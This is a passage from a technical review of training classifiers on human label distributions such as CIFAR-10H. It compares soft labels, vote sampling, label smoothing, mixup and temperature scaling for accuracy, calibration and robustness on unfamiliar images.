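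Morad and colleagues work out how much error the probabilities can contain before one-hot labels become the better choice. In their formulas, noisy probabilities give steadier training whenever the variance of the noise is smaller than each class's true probability. But they assume that the noise averages to zero. Sampling error from a limited number of voters fits that assumption, but shared confusion doesn't, because it shifts the votes on many similar pictures in the same direction, and a network can learn that shift.

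Singh and colleagues don't need the premise because they treat the votes themselves as the correct target, but their argument then supports only a network meant to predict people's answers.

### Sampling one vote per pass

Training goes through the whole set of pictures many times. On each pass, developers can replace a picture's full distribution with a one-hot label for a single class, drawn at random in proportion to the picture's votes. The deer picture would count as a horse in some passes and as a deer or a dog in others. Peterson and colleagues tried this on eight network architectures. For every architecture, cross-entropy on held-out human labels was within 0.01 of the result from ordinary soft-label training.

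Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, give a short proof that the two methods have the same expected loss. If $y$ is the class drawn from $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_y\right] = \sum_k p_k\,(-\log q_k) = H(p,q) .$$

The gradients also agree on average. With $e_y$ for the one-hot label of the drawn class, the gradient on one pass is $q - e_y$, and since the average of $e_y$ is $p$, the average gradient is $q - p$. Single gradients vary around this average. To see by how much, write $q - e_y$ as $(q - p) + (p - e_y)$. The second bracket averages to zero, so the cross-term disappears from the expected squared length:

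$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert q - e_y \rVert^2 = \lVert q - p \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p - e_y \rVert^2 = \lVert q - p \rVert^2 + 1 - \sum_k p_k^2 .$$

The extra variance, $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, is zero when the voters are unanimous and reaches 0.9 when they split evenly over ten classes. For the deer picture it is 0.54, about seven times the squared length of the average gradient in the example (0.08, if the other seven classes have equal probabilities). So sampling adds noise mainly on pictures that people disagree about. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's trained networks, the measured variance of the gradients had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the entropy of the votes.

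They expected the form of the label to matter more when votes are scarce. To test this, they drew 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per picture from the CIFAR-10H distributions and trained a network on those votes. They also tried a method they call multipass, which shuffles each picture's votes once and then uses them in order, one per pass. The table gives cross-entropy (lower is better) against the full human distributions on held-out pictures.

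| Votes per picture | Soft labels | Sampling | Multipass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Both one-vote methods beat soft labels at every number of votes, but the evidence is weak. Each figure averages only five training runs, and no single comparison remains significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. All three methods also did worse with 50 votes than with 25, which suggests that chance can produce differences of this size. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained on the full CIFAR-10H distributions, with ten runs per method, sampling and soft labels were practically equal (0.505 and 0.510).

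If the advantage with few votes is real, it can't come from extra information, because sampling repeatedly from five votes doesn't reveal how a sixth person would answer. The minimiser is still the five-vote distribution. A plausible explanation is that a fixed five-vote target contains the same errors on every pass, so the network can memorise them, while a changing label is harder to memorise. In line with this, the gains were larger on pictures whose few votes poorly matched the full distribution, although the correlation was weak (0.05 to 0.16). Keeping each sampled label for longer also raised the loss, from 0.503 with a new label every pass to 0.669 with a new one every 50 passes. Randomness seems not to be essential, since multipass follows a fixed order and did about as well as sampling.

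In a further control, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh gave each picture the vote distribution of another, randomly chosen picture. Accuracy fell to 12%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. This rules out the idea that any soft labels would work, but the test is crude because most pictures also got the wrong top class.

### Softness from other sources

Developers use several kinds of soft target that don't require anyone to vote on the picture. These make useful comparisons because each lacks some of the information in human votes. For a picture labelled deer, they differ in whether horse gets more probability than truck and whether a blurred deer gets a softer target than a clear one.

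| Source of softness | More for horse than for truck? | Softer for a blurred deer? |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | no | no |
| Mixup | only by chance | no |
| Class-average votes | yes | no |
| Teacher network | if the teacher has learned it | if the teacher has learned it |
| Human label distribution | yes | yes |

Label smoothing takes a little probability $\varepsilon$ from the labelled class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

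$$p_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K},$$

where $y$ is the one-hot label. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every deer picture gets 0.91 for deer and 0.01 for each other class. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* introduced the method to stop the scores from drifting apart, and for this it needs no knowledge of the pictures. The gap between the labelled class and the others now settles at 4.5. If human labels did no more than discourage overconfidence, label smoothing should work about as well.

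Mixup blends pairs of training pictures pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same randomly drawn proportion. A blend of 70% deer and 30% truck gets the target 0.70 deer and 0.30 truck. According to *mixup* (2017), this encourages the network's output to change linearly between training examples and reduces erratic predictions away from them. The softness of the label depends only on the mixing proportion, not on how hard either original picture was to recognise. Pavlovic and colleagues cite earlier findings that people don't label blended pictures according to the mixing proportions.

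Mixup can move a network away from the observed label frequencies. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example with two possible inputs, one with 25% positive labels and the other with 75%. A simple classifier that exactly matches both frequencies minimises the ordinary loss but not the mixup loss, because it does not fit the targets for blends of the two inputs.

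Class-average labels also come from human votes, but Peterson and colleagues gave every picture in a class the same target, that class's row of the confusion matrix, so there are only ten different targets. The network can learn from them that deer resemble horses more than they resemble trucks, but a sharp, obvious deer gets the same target as one that looks like a brown smudge. Comparing these labels with full human labels therefore shows whether the votes on individual pictures teach the network anything beyond which classes are generally similar.

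Sucholutsky and colleagues, by contrast, made labels that reflect how typical each picture is of its class but not which other classes it resembles. About 35 people rated each picture's typicality, and the researchers used the average rating as the probability of that class and split the rest evenly among the other nine. An odd-looking deer therefore gets a softer target than a typical one, but horse and truck get equal shares of the remainder.

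In knowledge distillation, developers train one network, the teacher, and then train a second, usually smaller one on the teacher's probabilities, often mixed with the one-hot labels. Like human votes, the teacher's outputs provide a separate distribution for each picture. The method is cheap because the teacher can label any number of pictures. The quality of the probabilities seems to matter more than the teacher's accuracy. Morad and colleagues converted ordinary teachers for CIFAR-100 into versions that average over many slightly different settings of the weights, which usually gives more reliable probabilities. These teachers were slightly less accurate than the originals, yet their students were more accurate in 11 of 12 pairings.

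However, a teacher learns only from its own training labels, and Peterson and colleagues warn that it may not learn the right similarities between classes. When they averaged the outputs of eight networks trained on one-hot labels, the result was closer to the human votes than any of the eight alone, but further from them than networks trained on the votes. The blended digits show a larger discrepancy of the same kind. Their original labels came from a network trained on MNIST, and many of the top labels changed when Pavlovic and colleagues re-annotated the images.

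## What happens to accuracy and calibration

### A small gain in accuracy

Peterson and colleagues trained eight network architectures from scratch on CIFAR-10H, once with the ground-truth labels and once with the human label distributions. For each version, they split the 10,000 pictures into ten parts, trained ten networks, leaving out a different part each time, and averaged the results. Because CIFAR-10H covers CIFAR-10's test pictures, they measured accuracy on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures instead.

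Training on the votes raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%, and every architecture improved. The networks classified about 500 more of the 50,000 pictures correctly, which is 6% fewer errors. They were weak networks because each was trained on only 9,000 pictures. In a separate experiment, the researchers first trained the same architectures on the 50,000 pictures with ordinary labels and then continued on the votes. They report only that accuracy did not fall. This fits the expectation that soft labels help most when pictures are scarce.

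Peterson and colleagues also introduced second-best accuracy, which measures how often a network's second choice matches people's second choice. If most people call a picture a cat and the rest mostly call it a dog, a network that ranks cat first and dog second scores higher than one that ranks cat first and truck second. On held-out pictures, networks trained on votes scored about five points higher than those trained on one-hot labels. Because the score measures agreement with people, a gain does not mean a network is more correct. The score is also of little use on the 36% of pictures with unanimous votes, where people have no second choice.

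The networks trained on votes were much less confident than the others when they were wrong, and only slightly less confident when they were right. This makes their confidence more useful for choosing which pictures to send to a human.

In 2026, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found a similar gain with a single architecture. They trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10H pictures and tested on the other 2,000, using ten random splits. They measured calibration error as the average gap between a network's confidence in its answers and how often those answers are right.

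| Training labels | Accuracy | Calibration error | Cross-entropy against the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 85.7% | 0.070 | 0.728 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.060 | 0.626 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.098 | 0.553 |
| Human label distribution | 86.9% | 0.019 | 0.510 |

Training on the human distributions gave accuracy 1.2 points higher than training on majority labels. Results varied by about one point from run to run, so over ten runs the difference is nearly three times its standard error. The gain is probably real but small. Mixup, which needs no annotators, raised accuracy by more than twice as much. Half a million human judgments are therefore poor value for a developer who cares only about accuracy.

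The human distributions cut the calibration error to about a quarter of its value under majority labels, while mixup had the worst calibration of all. Mixup rarely trains a network on a fully certain target, so its networks may be underconfident on easy pictures. However, the average squared distance between outputs and vote shares was slightly lower for mixup (0.150) than for the human distributions (0.155).

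### Fitting the votes and fitting the record

In the experiment with pretrained networks, Peterson and colleagues compared several kinds of label for the second stage of training. The table shows cross-entropy against the human votes on held-out pictures, both for Wide ResNet and averaged over all eight architectures.

| Labels in the second stage | Wide ResNet | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot, ground truth | 0.42 | 0.53 |
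| Mixup | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Class-average votes | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Human label distribution | 0.27 | 0.31 |

Even a perfect fit would not bring these losses to zero, because cross-entropy includes the entropy of the votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh report both the cross-entropy and the KL divergence of their networks, and the difference between the two is that entropy, about 0.15. Training can reduce only the KL divergence, which for Wide ResNet falls from about 0.27 with one-hot labels to 0.21 with class averages and 0.12 with human distributions.

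The gap between the last two rows shows what the votes on individual pictures add. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's control, which shuffled the votes among all pictures, cannot isolate this. About nine in ten deer pictures received the votes of another class, so shuffling removed the right answer along with the finer information. The network's cross-entropy was 2.297, almost the same as the $\log 10 \approx 2.303$ of a network that gives every class a probability of 0.1.

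A fairer control would swap votes only between pictures of the same class. Each deer picture would then have the votes for some deer picture, but the network could not predict which one, so its best output would be the average of the votes over all deer pictures. Class-average labels provide that average directly, so they remove only the information specific to each picture.

In all eight architectures, training on individual votes gave a loss 0.07 to 0.09 lower than training on class averages. On average, this difference is about a third of the total improvement over one-hot labels. Class averages gave the other two thirds, and some of that improvement requires no human information. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiment, label smoothing closed nearly half of the cross-entropy gap between majority labels and human distributions, although it treats horse and truck as equally likely alternatives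 to deer.

Pretrained networks that continued training on human distributions fit the votes better than those that continued on one-hot labels, but they did not fit the ground-truth labels better. Their loss against the ground truth was the same in one architecture (ResNet, 0.19) and 0.01 to 0.03 higher in the other seven. For Shake-Shake, the strongest of the eight, the loss was 0.10 with human distributions and 0.07 with one-hot labels.

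Training on human votes unavoidably raises a strong network's ground-truth loss somewhat. About 94.9% of individual CIFAR-10H votes match the ground-truth label. If every picture had exactly that share, a network that reproduced the votes would have a ground-truth loss of $-\log 0.949 \approx 0.05$, and uneven shares push the figure higher. A network that is correct and certain can have a lower loss. In the networks that Peterson and colleagues trained from scratch, however, ground-truth loss fell from 0.7 to 0.5. These networks had learned from few pictures and were often confidently wrong, so soft labels reduced the loss on wrong answers by more than they increased it on correct ones.

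Greater accuracy does not necessarily make a strong network's predictions more like people's. Before the second stage, Shake-Shake had the lowest loss against the ground-truth labels but only the fourth-lowest against the human votes.

### Better labels or softer labels

Pavlovic and colleagues separate the gain from softness from the gain from corrected top labels by adding a third set of labels. They turn each human distribution into a one-hot label for its top class. These majority labels are one-hot like the original labels, so the two sets differ only in the top class. The full human distributions keep the majority labels' top class and add softness.

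They applied this to their re-annotated MNIST digits and to the artificially blended digits, with about 2,000 training images in each set. They used three small networks: one with a single hidden layer, one with two, and LeNet, an early convolutional network. Each result is an average of six runs. They report unanimous and disputed images separately because easy images would otherwise hide what happens on hard ones. The table covers the disputed images. Each cell lists the results for original labels, new majority labels and human distributions, in that order, all scored against the new annotations.

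| Digits | Network | Accuracy (%) | KL divergence from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | one hidden layer | 59.8 → 61.5 → 62.4 | 1.92 → 1.54 → 1.03 |
| MNIST | two hidden layers | 60.3 → 60.0 → 64.9 | 2.05 → 1.48 → 0.99 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 73.9 → 73.7 → 76.6 | 2.21 → 1.66 → 0.67 |
| Blended | one hidden layer | 53.9 → 55.2 → 59.8 | 1.53 → 0.92 → 0.55 |
| Blended | two hidden layers | 55.3 → 56.0 → 62.3 | 1.53 → 0.92 → 0.54 |
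| Blended | LeNet | 56.3 → 60.7 → 65.1 | 1.61 → 0.91 → 0.48 |

On MNIST, where few top labels changed, correcting them made little difference, but making the labels soft added 0.9 to 4.9 points. On the blended digits, making the labels soft added 4.4 to 6.3 points for images people disagreed about. Correcting the labels helped most on the blended digits that people found clear, where it added 9 to 15 points and making the labels soft added another 4 to 7.

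The effects of better labels and of softness are harder to separate for the blended digits than for MNIST. The original targets for the blended digits were a network's probabilities, already spread over several digits, so switching to one-hot majority labels both removed softness and changed the top class. The measured gain may therefore differ from the gain due to better labels alone.

The test sets are also small. MNIST contributes fewer than 200 disputed test images, so LeNet's 2.9-point gain from softness is five or six images per run. Pavlovic and colleagues found that the MNIST gains on disputed images were statistically significant for the two larger networks, but otherwise modest compared with the variation between runs.

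The effect on KL divergence is much larger. With the top class held fixed, soft labels reduced LeNet's divergence on disputed images by 60% for MNIST and 47% for the blended digits. On unanimous MNIST images they made almost no difference (0.175 with majority labels and 0.181 with human distributions), so an average over all images would have understated the benefit on disputed ones.

Training on soft labels improved accuracy even on MNIST images that all annotators labeled the same way, by 1.2 to 1.9 points. Unanimous training images have the same one-hot target under soft and hard labels, so the improvement must come from what the networks learned, or avoided learning, from the images annotators disagreed on.

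All of these scores use the annotators' majority as the answer key, which favours networks trained on annotators' votes. MNIST allows a check against something else. Its original labels record the digit the writer meant to write, and a sloppy 7 is still a 7 in that sense even if most readers see a 1. With the original labels as the key, the results on disputed images are:

| Network | Original labels | New majority labels | Human distributions |
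|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 56.6% | 58.0% | 58.9% |
| Two hidden layers | 57.9% | 56.4% | 60.2% |
| LeNet | 72.5% | 69.8% | 73.7% |

Training on majority labels made two of the three networks worse at identifying the digit the writer intended. Training on human distributions gave slightly better results than training on the writers' own labels in all three. A likely reason is that a majority label discards the votes of readers who saw the intended digit, while a distribution keeps them. The differences are one to two points, about the size of the variation between runs, so they are only weak evidence that human distributions can improve accuracy against the truth on disputed images.

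For disputed images among the blended digits, which network is more accurate depends on the labels used for scoring. A LeNet trained on the original network-generated labels reached 88% accuracy when scored against those labels, compared with 59% for one trained on human label distributions. When scored against the majority human label, the first network reached 56% and the second 65%.

For photographs, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's comparison rules out corrected labels as the explanation. Their baseline used the majority label, which is also the top class in the human distribution, so their gain of 1.2 points must come from the softness of the labels. The gain that Peterson and colleagues found could still come from corrected labels, since their baseline used the ground-truth labels.

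### Calibrated to the truth or to the crowd

To compute the usual calibration error, researchers sort pictures into bins according to the network's confidence in its answer. In each bin $b$ they compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers, then weight the gaps by the number of pictures $n_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr| .$$

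Measuring calibration requires a definition of a correct answer. A network is calibrated to the truth if its confidence matches how often it names the real class. The ground-truth label is usually the best available proxy for that class. A network is calibrated to the crowd if its confidence matches how often a randomly chosen annotator agrees with it.

Suppose 400 pictures of trucks all have correct ground-truth labels. On 300 of them, every annotator answers "truck". On the other 100, the truck is recognisable, but 30% of annotators answer "automobile". Network A predicts "truck" with a confidence of 0.99 on all 400 pictures. Network B does the same on the 300 undisputed pictures, but its confidence drops to 0.70 on the other 100.

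| Network | Error against the ground truth | Error against a random vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.065 |
| B | 0.083 | 0.008 |

All of B's answers match the ground truth, so its calibration error by that standard is $0.75 \times 0.01 + 0.25 \times 0.30 \approx 0.083$. A agrees with a random annotator 92.5% of the time, but its confidence is 99%. A therefore looks well calibrated only against the ground truth, and B only against the votes.

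The conflict arises because the annotators are mistaken about these trucks. If the 100 pictures were undecidable and the vote shares matched the true frequencies, about 30 would show automobiles, and B would be well calibrated to both the truth and the crowd. The two standards conflict when vote shares differ from the true frequencies, as they do when annotators share a confusion, make slips or rush.

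Gheibi and Ghazizadeh do not state which labels they scored the network against, so their calibration error of 0.019 does not show whether training on human distributions brought it closer to the true classes or to the annotators' judgments. A low calibration error can also accompany poor accuracy. Their network trained on shuffled labels had an error of 0.029, much lower than that of the network trained on majority labels, because it gave each class a probability of about a tenth and was right about a tenth of the time.

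In text classification, which training method gives better calibration can depend on whether calibration is measured against the majority label or the vote shares. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data with 100 human answers per pair. Against the majority label, calibration error was 0.036 for training on majority labels and 0.098 for training on the votes. Against the vote shares, with the error averaged over all classes, it was 0.090 and 0.031. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 76.9% and 77.8%.

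Tao and colleagues studied this conflict for networks that have already finished training. Developers often correct such a network with temperature scaling, which divides all its scores by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

A temperature above 1 softens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers normally choose $T$ by minimising cross-entropy against one-hot labels on held-out images.

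If those one-hot labels are majority labels, a picture with a 70–30 vote gets the same label as one with a 100–0 vote. Raising the network's confidence in that label always reduces the loss on the picture, even above 0.70. Tao and colleagues prove under simplifying assumptions that the resulting temperature is too low to match the votes. In an artificial dataset with one disputed group of points, split 70–30, the usual method gave a temperature of 0.62. Calibration error against the majority label fell from 3.3% to 1.1%, while the error against the votes rose from 6.3% to 9.6%.

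They then tested two accurate networks on CIFAR-10H, fitting the adjustments on half the images and scoring them on the other half. The first two result columns give calibration error against randomly drawn votes, and the last two give cross-entropy against the vote shares. The linear map in the last row adjusts each class score using all ten.

| Adjustment | Error, ResNet-50 | Error, ViT-B/16 | Cross-entropy, ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy, ViT-B/16 |
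|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97% | 4.99% | 0.692 | 0.678 |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 4.29% | 4.48% | 0.363 | 0.346 |
| Temperature fitted to votes | 1.51% | 0.85% | 0.293 | 0.278 |
| Linear map fitted to votes | 1.25% | 0.72% | 0.271 | 0.255 |

The temperature for ResNet-50 was 2.03 when fitted to majority labels and 3.18 when fitted to votes. If a network gives its answer a probability of 0.9999 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes, the lower temperature reduces that probability to 0.97 and the higher one to 0.80. The same kind of linear map is more flexible than a single temperature, but it did slightly worse when fitted to the wrong target, majority labels, leaving errors of 4.46% and 4.70%.

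Tao and colleagues call a label drawn at random from the annotators the "true label", and regard the vote distribution as the correct target because they treat disagreement as irreducible uncertainty. This is doubtful for CIFAR-10H. Only 95.4% of votes match the majority label on average, so no network can agree with a random annotator more often than that, and a network calibrated to the votes must keep its average confidence at or below 95.4%. But ResNet-50 was 97.3% accurate and ViT-B/16 was 98.1% accurate. If those figures refer to the ground-truth labels, as accuracy on this dataset usually does, the networks make fewer mistakes than the annotators, and calibrating them perfectly to the votes would leave them underconfident about the truth by at least 1.9 and 2.7 points respectively.

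Tao and colleagues accept that adjusting a network to the votes worsens its calibration to majority labels. They suggest that users who need calibration to majority labels fit an ordinary temperature afterwards. If the earlier adjustment was also a temperature, the second fit cancels it, because dividing the scores by one number and then another is the same as dividing once by their product. The network would end up with the temperature it would have had if fitted to majority labels alone. A developer has to choose whether the probabilities should match the votes or the majority labels.

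### How much a temperature can recover

Adjusting a finished network takes far less work than training one on votes. Its benefit on photographs can be roughly estimated from the cross-entropies that Tao and colleagues report. The lowest possible cross-entropy is the entropy of the votes, about 0.15. For both networks, fitting a temperature to majority labels closed about 60% of the gap between the unadjusted cross-entropy and this minimum. Fitting it to votes closed about 75%, and the linear map closed about 80%.

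That brings these networks to losses of 0.26 to 0.29, close to the 0.26 and 0.27 that Peterson and colleagues obtained from their two best architectures by training on votes. The comparison is loose because Tao and colleagues used different architectures and pretrained them on a much larger collection of photographs. Still, it suggests that much of the improvement credited to training on votes could come from correcting overconfidence.

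Choosing a temperature also takes very few votes per picture. With ResNet-50, one randomly drawn vote per picture gave almost the same calibration error as all 51 (1.53% against 1.51%), because the temperature is a single number fitted to thousands of pictures. Tao and colleagues also tried fitting it without any votes. They measured how far the network's average probability for the majority label fell short of 1, spread that amount evenly over the classes, as in label smoothing, and fitted the temperature to the resulting labels. The calibration error was 1.57% for ResNet-50 and 2.37% for ViT-B/16. This method can work only when the network's average uncertainty is similar to the average disagreement among people.

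A direct test would adjust one copy of a network and train another on the votes. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on text. Its main dataset contains Instagram comments that five people graded for the severity of cyberbullying, and the grades were unanimous on only 4.1% of comments. It also used data on irony and on abusive messages. The table shows how much each step closed the gap between the error of a model trained on majority labels and the lowest error possible with so few votes. Error is the squared distance from the vote shares.

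| Text data | Temperature fitted to majority labels | Map fitted to votes | Training on votes as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberbullying | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| Irony | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| Abuse | 27% | 22% | 32% |

Training on votes added only three to five points beyond the best adjustment. On the abuse data, every method closed only about a third of the gap, so Bisharat and colleagues go too far in concluding that adjusting the temperature recovers most of the available improvement on all three datasets.

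Kohli, also working on text, found much less benefit from temperature. It lowered the KL divergence from the votes from 0.226 to 0.212, about a sixth of the improvement from training on votes, which lowered it to 0.136. The results probably differ from the others because some models were more overconfident to begin with. Kohli's model was already well calibrated to the majority labels, so the fitted temperature was about 1.05 and changed almost nothing. Tao and colleagues applied temperature to a badly overconfident model on the same collection of sentence pairs, and cross-entropy against the votes fell from 1.384 to 0.886, even with a temperature fitted to majority labels.

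Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every item, so it cannot add doubt about one picture without also changing a similar output on another. Label smoothing has the same limitation during training. To measure the harm, Kohli divided the sentence pairs into three groups by how much people disagreed. The table shows KL divergence from the votes, with the share of probability that smoothing spread evenly over the classes.

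| Training labels | Low disagreement | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Label smoothing, 30% | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Label smoothing, 50% | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Human label distribution | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy smoothing beat the human distributions on the most disputed pairs, but its error on clear pairs was more than twice as large as theirs. Only the human distributions did well on pairs at every level of disagreement. This agrees with the result on photographs, where votes on individual pictures improved the fit beyond class averages. A separate measurement is needed to tell whether a model's uncertainty rises on the same items as people's.

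A model trained on people's votes has an advantage when it is tested on votes from the same people. Kohli therefore trained on the answers of 80 annotators and scored the models against the other 20. Training on human distributions still gave a lower divergence than the best label smoothing (0.171 against 0.212), so the models had learned more than the quirks of particular annotators. But the 20 people came from the same population as the 80 and would tend to make the same mistakes, so a model that had learned a shared confusion would score well on this test because of it.

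## What happens on unfamiliar and attacked images

In the image experiments so far, the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures. Peterson and colleagues also argue that training on human votes makes a classifier more robust, both to pictures from a different source and to pictures altered to cause errors. The evidence for the first claim is modest, and the evidence for the second does not hold up well.

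### Pictures from other sources

Peterson and colleagues used three further test collections, each less like CIFAR-10 than the one before. For two of them, they took photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and shrank them to the size of CIFAR-10 images.

| Test collection | What it contains |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 2,000 new pictures with the same mix of narrower classes as CIFAR-10 |
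| CINIC-10 (ImageNet part) | 210,000 photographs from matching classes, such as airliners and bombers for airplane |
| ImageNet-Far | photographs from related classes, such as ibexes and gazelles for deer and zebras for horse |

The labels in ImageNet-Far are looser than those in the other two datasets. Ibexes and gazelles are labeled "deer" because that is the nearest of the ten available classes, although an ibex is a goat and a gazelle is an antelope. The test measures whether a network groups a new kind of animal with the most similar known one.

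For the networks trained from scratch on 9,000 pictures, replacing one-hot labels with human label distributions raised accuracy on every collection for all eight architectures. Average accuracy on ImageNet-Far rose from 49.4% to 51.4%, twice the one-point gain on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Peterson and colleagues conclude that human labels help more as the test pictures become less familiar. The gain is larger in percentage points, but because errors are three times as common on ImageNet-Far, human labels removed a smaller share of them, about 4% compared with 6% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy still fell by 33.1 points from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-Far for the networks trained on human label distributions, compared with 34.1 points for the others.

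The loss against the ground-truth labels fell much further, from 2.9 to 1.8 on ImageNet-Far. The networks trained on one-hot labels named the right class about half the time, but their loss was higher than the 2.3 they would have got by assigning every class a probability of 0.1. They must have been very confident in many of their wrong answers.

Temperature scaling could have fixed much of this without any votes. A high enough temperature turns any output into nearly equal probabilities, so the best temperature would have brought the loss down to 2.3 or lower, which is at least about half of the improvement. But a temperature fitted on familiar pictures might be too low for unfamiliar ones, so the gain in practice could be smaller.

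### How much of the gain needs human votes

Peterson and colleagues compared human labels with mixup and class-average votes on CIFAR-10.1, but report no such comparison for the two ImageNet collections. They tested the pretrained networks after further training on each kind of label. The table shows loss against the ground-truth labels on the class-balanced version of CIFAR-10.1, for three architectures and averaged over all eight. "Sampled votes" means one vote drawn at random for each picture on each training pass.

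| Labels in the second stage | ResNet preact | PyramidNet | Shake-Shake | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, ground truth | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Mixup | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Class-average votes | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Human label distribution | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Sampled votes | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Training on class averages gave a lower loss than training on the full human distributions in two architectures, ResNet preact and PyramidNet. On average, it produced about 85% of the full distributions' improvement over one-hot labels, compared with two thirds when models were scored on how well they matched people's votes. Information about which classes people generally confuse was therefore enough for most of the gain on new pictures. The votes on individual pictures matter more for predicting where people will disagree than for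 assigning probability to the right class.

Sampling from the same votes lowered the average loss by a further 0.02, a larger improvement than came from using individual votes instead of class averages. The extra randomness in training may have helped, but nobody tried sampling from the class averages to check. These differences are all small for a test of 2,000 pictures, and Peterson and colleagues give no margins of error for them.

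Mixup did better than the human distributions in two architectures and worse in six. It raised the loss above the one-hot baseline in three of the more accurate networks, so it was a weak comparison for those. Neither mixup nor class averages did better than sampled votes in any architecture, though each tied once. Human labels therefore mostly keep their advantage over mixup on CIFAR-10.1 when measured by loss.

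Human labels also helped weak networks more than strong ones. They lowered the loss by an average of 0.10 in the four architectures with the highest loss after one-hot training, compared with 0.03 in the other four and only 0.01 for Shake-Shake.

An experiment by Collins and colleagues shows how much label softness alone can achieve. They trained networks on 7,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and changed the labels of only 900 pictures, most of them contested. As controls, they replaced those 900 labels with random or uniform ones. For testing, they held back 100 pictures from the mostly contested set and 3,000 ordinary ones, but they had none from another source. The table shows cross-entropy against human labels.

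| Labels for the 900 pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Mostly contested test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 2.03 | 4.46 |
| Random | 1.77 | 3.09 |
| Uniform | 1.60 | 2.92 |
| CIFAR-10H votes | 1.33 | 2.56 |

Uniform labels contain no information about the picture, but they produced about 60% of the improvement that human votes did on the ordinary pictures and about 80% on the contested ones. Much of the benefit came from making the networks less certain.

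Collins and colleagues also compared human votes with label smoothing, this time drawing one person's vote per picture for each training batch. On the ordinary pictures, the loss was 1.37 with smoothing and 1.29 with CIFAR-10H votes. On the contested pictures, it was 2.67 with smoothing and 2.46 with the votes. Human votes gave the lower loss on both sets, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (for the contested pictures, ±0.33 with smoothing and ±0.21 with votes). There still seems to be no comparison of human votes and label smoothing on pictures from a different source.

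Experiments on text give mixed results. For *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, Wright and Augenstein (2022) trained a language model on crowd labels for four tasks and tested it on data from other sources or other annotators. Soft labels beat expert labels in two tasks with small training sets, judging whether one sentence follows from another and a task on causal claims in medical texts. For tagging parts of speech, expert labels alone worked best.

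The results also depended on how the researchers turned votes into probabilities. Classifiers trained on plain vote shares were much worse at detecting toxic comments than those trained on probabilities from two statistical models that estimate each annotator's reliability. No single method was best on all four tasks. Wright and Augenstein got the most consistent scores by combining the distributions from several methods into one, for instance by choosing the distribution with the smallest total divergence from all of them. If this carries over to images, part of the benefit on unfamiliar data depends on correcting the votes before training.

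### Pictures that belong to none of the classes

A photograph of a house number belongs to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the useful response is to flag it. Developers do this by computing an uncertainty score from the network and rejecting pictures that score above a threshold. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

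There is no strong reason to expect human votes to help a network detect images from outside its known classes. The CIFAR-10H workers had to choose one of the ten classes, so their votes can show doubt between those classes but not that an image belongs to none of them. Learning to be uncertain about a blurred deer could even make a network harder to use as a detector, because ambiguous images of known classes and images of unfamiliar things would both get high uncertainty scores.

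Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested how well networks detect unfamiliar images, using SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100, whose pictures look more like those of CIFAR-10. They compared networks trained on full vote distributions (soft labels) with networks trained on one vote at a time (sampling), using six uncertainty scores. On SVHN, sampling did better on five of the six. With the energy score, which combines all the raw class scores into one number, the AUROC was 0.879 for sampling and 0.863 for soft labels. But results varied by 0.03 to 0.04 between runs, and the two figures come from different numbers of runs.

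On CIFAR-100, sampling did better on all six scores, by 0.002 to 0.009. Two differences had a p-value of 0.019, which would not remain significant after correcting for six comparisons. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh link the gains to flatter minima, meaning that the loss of a network trained on sampled votes rises less steeply when its weights change. The largest curvature they measured was 105 with sampling and 242 with soft labels. Flatness alone does not ensure good performance, since the network trained on shuffled votes had the lowest curvature (18) but barely beat guessing.

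Both sides of this comparison used human votes, so it gives some evidence about how to present votes during training. It cannot show that training on votes helps a classifier detect unfamiliar images better than majority labels, label smoothing or mixup would.

### Small changes that fool a network

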